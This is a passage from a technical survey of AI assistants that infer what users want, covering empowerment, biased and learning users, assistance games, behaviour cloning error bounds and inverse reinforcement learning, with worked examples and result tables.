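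That would be a very good start, but much of it depends on which model plays the user. With adaptation to individuals, the score reached 88% when GPT-4.1 played the users, as it had for the training data, but 40% and 55% when two other language models did. The assistant seems to have learned partly what people want and partly how GPT-4.1 imagines them.

Xuan and colleagues also showed 34 people pairs of responses to everyday situations. The participants preferred the personalised assistant's response 62% of the time. Each participant then had ten interactions with an assistant that either adapted to their feedback, stayed the same, or alternated between the two. Those with the adaptive assistant gave higher average ratings for trust and comfort, though the groups were too small for a firm comparison.

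Xuan and colleagues argue that early mistakes are especially harmful because they can lead people to ignore an assistant or switch it off. This is plausible, but their participants judged illustrated scenarios in a single sitting. To measure the effect, researchers would have to let people use an assistant in their own work, vary how many mistakes it made in the first few days, and see who was still using it weeks later.

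### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant can avoid wrong guesses about the goal by not guessing at all. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose that it should instead increase the user's *empowerment*, a measure of how much the user's actions can affect what happens. Formally, the empowerment of a state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of $T$ user actions and $S_T$ is the state after the last one. The *mutual information* $I$ measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. If every action has a predictable effect, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the user can reach in $T$ steps.

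In an illustration by Du and colleagues, a person faces four closed doors. Door A is too small to walk through, B and C lead to different places, and D leads to the same place as C. Suppose the person can also stay put. With every door closed, staying put is the only possible outcome, so the empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. Opening B raises it to 1 bit, and opening C as well raises it to $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Opening A or D after that does not increase it further.

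This suits a new assistant because the calculation uses only the effects of actions, not the user's policy or the probabilities of the goals.

Du and colleagues compared the approach with goal inference in a simulated grid where a person was trapped by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The table shows the results of 100 trials in which four blocks surrounded the person in the centre. The average number of steps excludes failed trials.

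| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square in the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the person's real goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the mistake became permanent. The QMDP heuristic would not reliably prevent this because it assumes the assistant could correct the mistake on its next turn. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment always freed them, but they took almost twice as long as with goal inference given the correct pair of candidate goals.

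Empowerment takes too long to compute exactly in more complicated tasks, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute in a study with 20 people. The substitute simulates ten random sequences of actions and measures how widely the results vary. Participants played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site, while a copilot program adjusted their commands. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot had been trained to increase empowerment and 17% of the time when it hadn't. Both copilots had also received rewards for landing in the right place, so the study shows that empowerment is a useful addition to ordinary training, but not that it would be enough by itself.

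People often don't want more options. A spacecraft that has landed can go almost nowhere, so landing reduces empowerment even when it is the goal of the game. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Finishing a task often removes options in the same way, as when a cook puts the ingredients for one dish into the oven.

Empowerment also counts every reachable state equally, including states no one would want to be in. If the folder assistant looked only one click ahead, it would give the same rating to any three shortcuts that led to three folders the user could not already reach in one click. With 226 folders, that is hardly better than choosing at random. Empowerment is more useful when something is blocking the user and removing it would help with almost any goal.

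Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. In their failed trials, an assistant that switched to increasing empowerment would have moved the block off the goal, because that gave the person one more place to go. An assistant can use the break-even rule to decide when to switch. It can clear obstacles whenever no goal is probable enough to justify specific help, and otherwise help the user reach the probable goal.

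## What happens when the user is not nearly rational, or changes?

An assistant that models its user with a Boltzmann policy allows for random mistakes, which rarely mislead it for long. A *systematic* error has a lasting cause, such as a false belief, a habit or impatience, so the user keeps making it. Under this model, the assistant can explain a user who keeps going the wrong way only by inferring a different goal, so further observations can make it surer of the wrong goal.

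### Looking for the flour

Suppose a kitchen has four closed cupboards, which hold rice, sugar, lentils and flour. The user is equally likely to want any one of the four. Opening a cupboard and taking an ingredient each have a reward of −1, and an opened cupboard stays open. The assistant knows where everything is. The user has just moved in and doesn't, so they open cupboards at random and take what they want as soon as they see it.

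This user wants flour and happens to find it last. An assistant with $K = 1$ that assumes the user knows the contents expects the best move with probability 0.475 and each of the other three with probability 0.175. The table compares the probability it gives to flour with the probability given by an assistant that knows the user is searching.

| The user opens the cupboard with | Assumes the user knows the contents | Knows the user is searching |
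|---|---|---|
| rice | 17% | 25% |
| sugar | 13% | 33% |
| lentils | 11% | 50% |
| flour | 25% | 100% |

The assistant that assumes the user has full knowledge treats each opened cupboard as a sign that the user wanted what was inside. After the third cupboard, it therefore gives rice and sugar a 30% chance each of being what the user wants, although the user has seen both and left them. The other assistant learns nothing from the first cupboard and then rules out each ingredient the user leaves behind.

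Changing $K$ doesn't help. With $K = 3$, the probability of flour after the third cupboard falls to 2%, and as $K$ approaches zero it only returns to its initial 25%. The error comes from deriving the starting model from Q-values that assume the user knows everything the assistant knows. The hidden-goal MDP is not at fault, because the open cupboards are part of the state and the user's policy may depend on them. An assistant that recognised the search could help without guessing, by telling the user what is in each cupboard.

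### Bias can hide a goal or reveal it

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect of such errors in simulation, since nobody can look up what a real person truly wants. They altered the equation for the Q-values to produce eight kinds of imperfect user, such as one who looked only a few steps ahead and one who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. When an assistant treated a biased user as merely noisy, its estimate of what the user wanted could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. An assistant that knew the kind of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed random noise.

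A bias that the assistant knows about can be useful. For seven of the eight kinds of user, at some strength of the bias, behaviour revealed more about the user's wishes than perfectly rational behaviour did. In a driving example, a driver who plans well behaves the same way whether they prefer high or low speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't. Random error can also be informative. A perfectly rational user's choices show only which option is best for them, while the frequency of a noisy user's mistakes also shows how much better it is.

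### Inferring the bias along with the goal

If the assistant doesn't know the user's bias, it can treat the bias as a second unknown. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, give an assistant probabilities over combinations of what the user wants and how they err. They count limited knowledge as a bias, so the kitchen fits their scheme. In the notation used here, with $\theta$ for the bias and $a'$ for the assistant's latest advice, the update is

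$$P(g,\theta \mid O_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(g,\theta \mid O_{t-1})\;\pi(a \mid s, a', g, \theta)$$

Suppose the assistant in the kitchen begins with even odds that the user knows what is in the cupboards. After the user opens the third cupboard, the assistant puts the probability that they want flour at 36%, and after the fourth, at 85%. By then it also puts the probability that the user is searching at 80%, because someone who knew the kitchen would be unlikely to open all four.

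De Peuter and Kaski's assistant mainly gives advice. In their user model, the user first chooses an action by a Boltzmann rule and then decides whether to switch to the assistant's suggestion. If the user thinks the suggestion is better than that action by $d$, the probability of switching is $e^{\beta d}/(1+e^{\beta d})$. With $\beta = 1$, a user accepts a suggestion that seems two points better 88% of the time, and one that seems two points worse 12% of the time. A biased user misjudges $d$ and may reject good advice, and the assistant learns something about the bias from the rejection.

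In one test, simulated users planned a day trip from 100 possible sights, and about half of them refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Across 75 trips, users with the advising assistant had better plans than those with any competing method from the 18th interaction onwards. A version that could also edit the plan itself was ahead from the eighth, partly because it could add distant sights without asking. Such edits make the plan fit the user's true preferences better, but they remove the user's chance to veto a mistake.

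In the other test, simulated users managed stocks of three products and planned for a single estimate of demand, which was too high for optimists and too low for pessimists. The table shows the average total reward in 20 runs.

| Help given | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Assistant watches, infers the reward, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Assistant acts, but can hand back control | 163.1 |
| Assistant advises | 185.5 |
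| Assistant advises or acts | 175.0 |
| Assistant knows the reward and acts | 187.6 |

Advice did almost as well as full knowledge, probably because users could reject suggestions based on wrong inferences. Advice also required users to make every decision. When users were willing to take only a few actions, the assistant did best by acting on its starting probabilities without consulting the users.

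Inferring the bias gave better results in both tests than assuming that every user had it or that none did. However, the simulated users followed the assistant's user model exactly, apart from the values the assistant didn't know. The tests therefore show that an assistant can work out which of the biases on its list a user has, but not what happens when the real bias is missing from the list, as it often would be with people.

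### Predicting consistent players

A prior over whole policies doesn't need such a list, because it can capture any consistent habit that doesn't hurt the person's results too much. Laidlaw and Dragan tested theirs on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. At each moment in episodes of about three minutes, the model predicted a player's next action from what that player had done so far. It predicted nearly as well as *behaviour cloning*, a model trained on many recordings of other people to predict their actions from the state of the game. An ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing.

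That comparison makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it is. Most of the players' actions in the recordings were "stay", which does nothing, so a model could score well mainly by predicting pauses. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the pauses, the Boltzmann model improved, but the other two were still better.

Laidlaw and Dragan also used the different models to train robots to work with a partner. Robots trained with the distribution over policies worked better with a simulated human than robots trained with the Boltzmann model. But a version that could remember its partner's earlier actions did about as well as one that couldn't. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from practising with a wide variety of partners and little from adapting to each one, though they suggest that the version with memory may have been harder to train.

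The players' goal was known throughout, so these experiments tested prediction rather than goal inference. An unusual route to a known goal must be a habit or a mistake, but when the goal is unknown, the same route could also mean the person wants something else.

### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Suppose a user always goes north. They may want the gold in the north and act rationally, or they may want the food in the south and always choose the worst action. They may also have no preference between the two and simply like going north. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so no number of observations can distinguish them, yet each calls for different help.

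Behaviour alone cannot fully separate what a person wants from how they err. This is called the *identifiability problem*, and *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) restates a general proof of it by Armstrong and Mindermann. Let $D$ be the user's method of planning, which turns a reward $r$ into a policy $D(r)$. For any other reward $r'$, we can define a planning method $D'$ that ignores its input and always returns $D(r)$. Then $D'(r') = D(r)$, so the pair $(D', r')$ explains the behaviour perfectly.

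An assistant that assumes the wrong bias can misread ordinary behaviour. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An assistant that assumes the student overvalues the near future might conclude that they enjoy writing at night and delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again. The better explanation is that the student underestimated the work.

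An assistant has to make some assumptions to make progress. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They need a second assumption, because someone who always maximises one reward looks the same as someone who always minimises its opposite. For this, they assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the assistant knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

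Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated user in grids of 14 by 14 squares. Six users, one optimal and five biased, always took the action they valued most. The other six were the same users with Boltzmann noise. A neural network learned to imitate each user's planning from 8,000 examples, and gradient descent then found the rewards that best explained the behaviour. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over each group of six.

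| What the method assumes or learns | Users without noise | Users with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal user | 87% | 47% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann user | 75% | 85% |
| Learns the bias, assuming the user is close to optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Learns the bias from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Assumes an optimal user, with an exact planner | 96% | 48% |

The first four methods use the neural network, which only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from this approximation outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. This holds for users without noise, for whom the exact planner did best even though it ignored their biases. For noisy users, the exact planner did far worse than either learning method, so the conclusion depends on how random a person's behaviour is.

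The method that assumed a near-optimal user needed that assumption to work. Shah and colleagues built it in by first training the network on optimal behaviour. Without that step, the method earned less than 3% of the maximum reward, but it predicted the users' actions unusually well. When the walls moved, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal user's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the initial training and 26% for the exact planner. An assistant can therefore predict well what a user will do next without understanding what they want, and a designer who checks a user model only by its predictions could easily miss this.

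### How much do small errors matter?

No user model will be exactly right, and even a small error in the model can lead the assistant to infer a badly wrong goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for actions that can vary continuously, such as turning a steering wheel. For any model and any set of observations, there is a user whose real policy differs from the model as little as one likes, but whose goal the assistant infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They measure the difference between the policy and the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Fern and Tadepalli applied to goal probabilities.

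The user in this proof is very odd, because Hong and colleagues change the policy only at the exact actions in the data. A driver of this kind might favour turning the wheel by exactly 12.3 degrees and hardly ever turn it by 12.2 or 12.4. For better-behaved users they prove a reassuring result. If $\theta^*$ is the list of numbers that describes what the user wants and $\tilde\theta$ is the assistant's estimate, then on average

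$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the user's policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assistant's model of it, and $c$ is larger when the user's choices depend more sharply on what they want. Halving the average divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

The result requires that the logarithm of each action's probability be a strongly concave function of the reward numbers. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them prefer vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this condition. Still, in experiments with simulated biases and with data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

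Their theorems concern a single best estimate, while the assistants described here keep probabilities over a list of goals. For these assistants, small errors matter most when they all make the same goal look more likely. Suppose two goals start out equally likely and the user's actions are equally likely under both, but the model treats each action as 10% more likely under the wrong one. After ten actions, the odds are off by a factor of $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, and the assistant gives the wrong goal a probability of 72%. If the errors raised the odds of each goal equally often, they would almost cancel.

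### Users who are still learning what they like

So far, the user has always known what they want. Someone arranging a new desk may not, and may try several layouts to find out. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a simple version of this. A *multi-armed bandit* is a set of options, named after slot machines, each of which pays off with an unknown probability. In every round the user requests an option, and the assistant decides which one the user gets. Only the user sees whether it paid off.

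If the user already knows what they like and only slips now and then, the assistant can provide whichever option they request most often and make only a limited number of mistakes. The same rule can fail badly when the user is still learning what they like. Suppose a user knows that they enjoy tea half the time and has never tried coffee, which they would enjoy 80% of the time. If their first coffee is bad, they may go back to ordering tea. The assistant then keeps serving tea, so the user never gets the evidence that would change their mind, and their requests look like a settled preference. An assistant that keeps serving each drink occasionally, but less and less often, avoids this problem as long as the user most often requests the drink with the best average so far.

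Chan and colleagues tested which wrong user models do harm by training an assistant for each of several types of user, then pairing each assistant with the other types. The table shows how many extra payoffs the assistant produced over 50 rounds with four options, compared with no help.

| How the user really chooses | Correct model | Assumes the user mostly picks the best option so far | Assumes the user already knows the best option |
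|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly picks the best option so far | 2.13 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option if it paid off, otherwise switches | 3.75 | 0.94 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option according to the chance that it is the best | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Gives extra credit to uncertain options | 2.43 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

The usual near-rational starting model assumes that users already know their preferences. That assumption harmed every type of learner except the one who favoured uncertain options. Assuming a simple learner helped all four imperfect learners, even when the assistant assumed the wrong kind. An assistant trained for the almost optimal learner did harm in nearly every pairing. It seems safer to assume that the user is learning clumsily than that they have finished learning or learn perfectly. The users were simple programs, though,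 so the ranking of these assumptions might differ for real people.

The easiest learner to help repeated an option if it paid off and otherwise switched. Alone, this learner never settles on the best option. But the assistant can infer from each request whether the last round paid off, so it can learn which option is best. Together they lost only 3.5 payoffs compared with always choosing the best option, while the best learner working alone lost 3.2.

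In a variant where the assistant could either choose an option itself or let the user choose, it first tried out options for the user, then watched what they chose, and finally settled on their apparent favourite. It began by trying out options only if it modelled the user as learning.

### Help changes the behaviour it relies on

The assistant's actions also change what the user does. Someone who used to go north first may go east if the assistant opens the east door, or wait to see which door it opens. An assistant that starts by watching learns how the user acts alone, and some of what it learned stops being true once it begins to help.

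Suppose an assistant with $K = 1$ and $\alpha_0 = 10$ has watched the user fetch the gold 50 times, always going north first. It then starts opening the east door, and the user always goes through it. If the assistant uses the same counts for the square whether or not a door is open, it first gives going east a probability of 0.07 and needs 52 assisted trips to raise that above one half. If it multiplies all its old counts by 0.9 before each new trip, it needs only eight. But it then never has more than about ten trips' worth of evidence, even about habits that don't change.

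Fern and colleagues' model avoids mixing the two kinds of behaviour because its states record which door is open. The counts from unaided trips stay correct, but they don't apply once a door is open, so in those states the assistant has to use its starting model. De Peuter and Kaski handle the immediate reaction to help by making the advice an input to the user model. Neither approach covers slower changes, such as when a user gradually stops learning their way around because the assistant always opens the doors.

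### Users who act to be understood

People who know that someone is trying to help them often make their wishes clearer. A cook might put the flour on the counter early so that a helper can see what is coming. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL, which allows for this behaviour. The user and the assistant play a game with a shared reward that only the user knows. Each chooses a policy with the other in mind, so the solution includes the user's policy. The hidden-goal MDP doesn't allow for this because it takes the user's policy as given. Researchers now often call CIRL games *assistance games*.

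In a CIRL game, the user's best action balances making progress towards the goal against giving the assistant information about it. Like hidden-goal MDPs, these games are usually too hard to solve exactly, and two papers from July 2026 explore ways around this.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) illustrates the problem with building blocks. A user and a robot have stacked one block on another. The user will add one more block, and then the robot will add one. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

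Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of $b$, and the user places a block at the side. A rational user who ignores the robot would always do this for the wide shape, and half the time for the tall one, because either order works. The robot's new probability for the wide shape is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is 0.2, this is only one third, so the robot places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the user starts on top instead, the wide shape is already impossible. So whenever $b$ is below one third, a user who wants the wide shape cannot get it, however rational the robot assumes they are. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*.

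They remove it by assuming that the user anticipates the robot's reply. Suppose $b$ is 0.2 and the robot follows the rule above, but with some Boltzmann noise ($K = 1$) in its choice of block. A user who wants the tall shape can expect 1.76 points after starting on top, because that leaves little doubt, and 1.32 after starting at the side. A user who wants the wide shape can expect 0.68 points after starting at the side and −0.24 after starting on top. Each goal now has a different best first move, so a robot that knows this can take a block at the side as a sign of the wide shape and respond correctly.

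Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round of reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy in every game where each goal has its own signal and signalling reduces nobody's reward. The calculation takes no longer than solving the task with a known goal. Their robot needs a complete list of goals, and the proof assumes a perfectly rational user. That assumption matters a lot in the example. With $b = 0.2$, a side block raises the probability of the wide shape to 71% if the user's $K$ is 5, but only to 31% if it is 1, no better than with the simpler robot.

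It also matters whether the user is signalling. Suppose a rational user acts without considering the robot and wants the tall shape 80% of the time. The simpler robot is wrong 20% of the time, whenever the user wants the wide shape. The robot that expects signals gets all of those cases right but misreads the user in half of the cases where the user wants the tall shape, so it is wrong 40% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that this robot at least lets the user determine the outcome, because the user can still get either shape whatever the robot's initial belief. A user could learn to exploit this after a few failures, but their tests involved no people, so it is unknown how quickly that would happen.

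In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the user and assistant learn a shared code through repetition. In each round, the user has a new wish, hidden from the assistant, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The paper gives efficient learning methods for both sides. In the long run, the pair earns at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward they would have earned with the best fixed pair of policies chosen with hindsight.

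They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption about computational complexity is false. A user with only a few possible actions cannot signal every wish separately, so the assistant has to choose one response for each action to satisfy as many wishes as possible overall. A well-known hard problem, covering as many items as possible with a fixed number of sets, is a special case of this task.

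Without agreement in advance, the total shortfall from the 63% level grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$. Halving that average takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two sides start with a shared code for announcing policy changes, the average shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

This requires a lot of the user, who has to follow a prescribed learning method, change policy only rarely, and let the assistant see the reward after every round. An assistant in a hidden-goal MDP doesn't see the reward. The guarantee allows the user's wishes to change from round to round, but not in response to what happens in the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if wishes can adapt to the interaction in the worst possible way, the losses never disappear in some games. With ten possible user actions,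 any pair of learning methods can lose at least 0.41 points per round, out of a maximum of one. Real users are unlikely to change their minds in the worst possible way, but the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that influences what its user wants.

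## What can be learned from demonstrations alone?

An assistant that starts from a wrong assumption about its user can keep misreading them. It could instead learn the user's policy from *demonstrations*, recordings of the states a person was in and the actions they took there. The simplest method is to count how often the person took each action in each state, but this gives no estimate for states missing from the recordings. Other methods cover those states, either by treating similar states alike or by inferring the person's goal.

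This approach is older than Fern and colleagues' work. In the early 1990s, Mahadevan, Mitchell and others built *learning apprentices*, programs that learned by watching an expert work, and Mitchell and colleagues built a calendar assistant that learned from its user in the same way. In *programming by demonstration*, the subject of a 1993 book by Cypher and of later work by Lau and colleagues, the user carries out a task by hand and the computer learns to repeat it. Fern and colleagues point out that researchers usually tested such systems by measuring how quickly they learned to imitate the user. The email program that needed about 40 examples was another such system.

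### Imitating is not the same as helping

Fern and colleagues compare an assistant to a secretary, who learns the boss's habits in order to help, not to take over the boss's job. In the folder search, a recording of the user contains thousands of clicks but no example of choosing three folders to display, so the assistant has nothing to copy. It can use the recording only to predict the user and has to work out its own actions some other way.

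Imitation makes more sense if the assistant can do everything the user can without burdening the user. Even then, the assistant has to infer the user's goal first, because perfectly copying how someone fetches gold doesn't help a user who wants wood. Once it knows the goal, it may not need the demonstration, since it can often plan a route without one.

*Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) measured what recordings of a user add when the assistant and the user have different actions. The simulated users walked through a grid of 49 squares to one of four goals, and each user had a fixed favourite. The assistant could only open a shortcut through a wall, for a small penalty, and had to decide before the user moved. In most versions, it had already seen the first four steps of four earlier episodes by the same user, each with a different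 layout. It then learned by trial and error when a shortcut was worth opening.

| Helper | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Never opens the wall | −5.85 |
| Always opens the wall | −5.19 |
| Sees only the current layout | −4.82 |
| Also sees the user's earlier steps | −4.66 |
| Also practises predicting users' actions beforehand | −4.59 |
| Practises predicting users' goals instead | −4.59 |
| Knows the goal | −4.48 |

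Training an assistant to predict simulated users' actions helped as much as training it to predict their goals, and it didn't require anyone to label each recording with a goal. This is useful for a new assistant, which may have plenty of old recordings but no labels. However, the simulated users had only four possible goals and no bad habits, so the assistant had little to learn about each user.

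### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

Behaviour cloning, the method that did well at predicting Overcooked players, treats imitation as an ordinary prediction problem. It trains a neural network or some other learning model to predict the action the person took in each recorded state. The trained model, called a clone, can make a reasonable guess in a new state that resembles a recorded one. It needs no model of the task, not even of what the actions do. To help with goal inference, however, it needs the goal as an input along with the state. A clone trained on clicks alone predicts the same clicks whatever the user wants, so it can't be used to tell one goal from another.

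The method's best-known weakness is that mistakes can compound when the clone acts for itself. Standard learning theory assumes that test cases come from the same source as training cases, but a clone's own actions determine which state it faces next. One mistake can take it to a state the demonstrator never reached, where it has no examples to learn from and is more likely to make another mistake.

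Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone makes a mistake in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the demonstrator visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi^*$ the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ the clone's, then

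$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. No 100-step episode can cost more than that, so the limit is uninformative.

A clone that is right 99% of the time can do this badly. One example is a clone that always gets the first of 100 steps wrong but would get the other 99 right if it were still on the demonstrator's route. Its error rate on the recordings is 1%. When it acts alone, it leaves the route at once, and if it never finds its way back, every step has the maximum loss of 1.

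Errors that cancel out are less harmful. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. Say the sequence alternates between left and right, and the program slips 1% of the time. After one slip it is out of step, and it stays wrong until a second slip puts it right again. Adding up the chance of being wrong at each step $t$ gives the expected number of mistakes,

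$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

which comes to about 29 for 100 steps. A program that could see the correct previous item each time would make one.

The limit is much lower for a clone that is accurate in the states it reaches by itself. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate in those states, Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. When the demonstrator can recover from any mistake at a cost of 1, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most $1 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 1$. When one mistake ruins the rest of the episode, $u$ can be as large as 100, and the limit is no better than before.

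To train such a clone, Ross and colleagues use *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), which first lets an ordinary clone act. The demonstrator then says what they would have done in each state the clone reached. DAgger adds these answers to the old data and trains a new clone on everything. It repeats this for a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. Early clones tend to wander into states that a better clone would never reach, so the demonstrator can keep control part of the time in the first rounds. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

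Few users would put up with this, because after every round they would have to say what they would have done in situations they never got into. An assistant's errors can build up when it simulates the user several steps ahead, as rollout does, or takes over the task, but not when it only predicts the next click, because then the user chooses the next state. Help can also put the user in an unfamiliar state, such as a room with a door already open, but the user then acts in that state and supplies the missing example without being asked.

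### When errors build up less, or more

For years, the $T^2$ limit seemed to show that recordings alone were a poor substitute for correction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the gap came from how earlier work had trained and analysed clones. Their clone picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest total probability, instead of the one with the fewest mistakes. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, its extra cost is at most on the order of

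$$\frac{T \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the clone can choose from. The older analysis has $T^2$ in place of $T$. With 1,000 candidate policies and 690 demonstrations of 100 steps each, the new limit is on the order of 1 and the old one on the order of 100. These are the same figures as in Ross and colleagues' comparison, but here the improvement doesn't require any corrections.

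The result requires that one of the candidate policies be the demonstrator's own and that the clone use the same rule at every step of the episode. Foster and colleagues also prove that, for demonstrators who vary their actions, growth with $T^2$ is unavoidable in general when every step can add to the loss. Correction can't remove this growth without further assumptions. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with total rewards put on the same scale, the clone's losses did not grow with episode length.

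People vary, partly because they slip. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the demonstrator follows a good policy but takes a random action in a fraction $\eta$ of steps, and the clone has to perform as well as the policy would without the slips. If the clone learns from recordings alone, the slips multiply the number of demonstrations needed by roughly $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, the factor is 2.8 if the person slips 1% of the time, 187 for 5% and about 46,000 for 10%. It grows this quickly because long demonstrations are rarely free of slips. Someone who slips 5% of the time completes 100 steps without a slip in only 0.6% of attempts. If the clone can ask the same error-prone person about the states it reaches, the number needed grows only polynomially with the length of the episode.

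An assistant meant to predict its user's actions should predict the user's slips too, and ordinary behavioural cloning is still sound for that. The exponential growth is a problem for an assistant that learns a task from its user and then does it for them.

Robots face a harder version of the problem because their actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that a clone's errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even when the machine it controls is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that no change to the learning procedure can prevent this, and studies committing to several actions at a time and collecting more varied demonstrations as remedies. Cloning is therefore safer for clicks in a folder tree than for robot arm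 movements.

### Inferring what the user values

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same recordings to look for a reward that would explain the person's actions, rather than copying them. It then predicts behaviour in new states by planning for that reward. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000 and noted that too many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng made the problem more manageable by describing the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of what happens, such as the number of doors opened.

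The grid of rooms shows how this works. A user fetching the gold can take a route with three doors that leads through a dark room, or a route with five doors that avoids it. In nine of ten recorded trips, the user takes the longer route. Let each door have a reward of −1 and each dark room a reward of $-w$, where $w$ is unknown. If the user chooses between the routes by the Boltzmann rule with $K = 1$, then

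$$P(\text{longer route}) = \frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5} + e^{-(3+w)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{2-w}}$$

Setting this equal to 0.9 gives $w = 2 + \ln 9$, or about 4.2. Avoiding a dark room is worth about four doors to this user.

In another part of the grid, which the user has never visited, the choice is between a four-door route through a dark room and a ten-door route that avoids it. The detour now takes six extra doors, so the same $w$ predicts that the user will go through the dark room 86% of the time. Counting makes no prediction here. A clone might well predict the detour, because the user nearly always avoids the dark in the recordings.

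If all ten trips had taken the longer route, no finite $w$ would fit best, which is the same problem that arises with zero counts. The *Bayesian* version of the method avoids it by starting with probabilities for different rewards. Suppose the assistant considers $w = 0$, 2 and 4 equally likely. After a single trip by the longer route, their probabilities become 0.08, 0.33 and 0.59. This is the same update as for the goal posterior, with rewards in place of goals.

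The *maximum-entropy* version, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, chooses the most random behaviour that has the same average features as the recordings. In the example, the model has to pass through 0.1 dark rooms per trip, as the user did, and it is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a modern form that minimises

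$$J^*(\theta) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta \cdot \phi(\tau_i)$$

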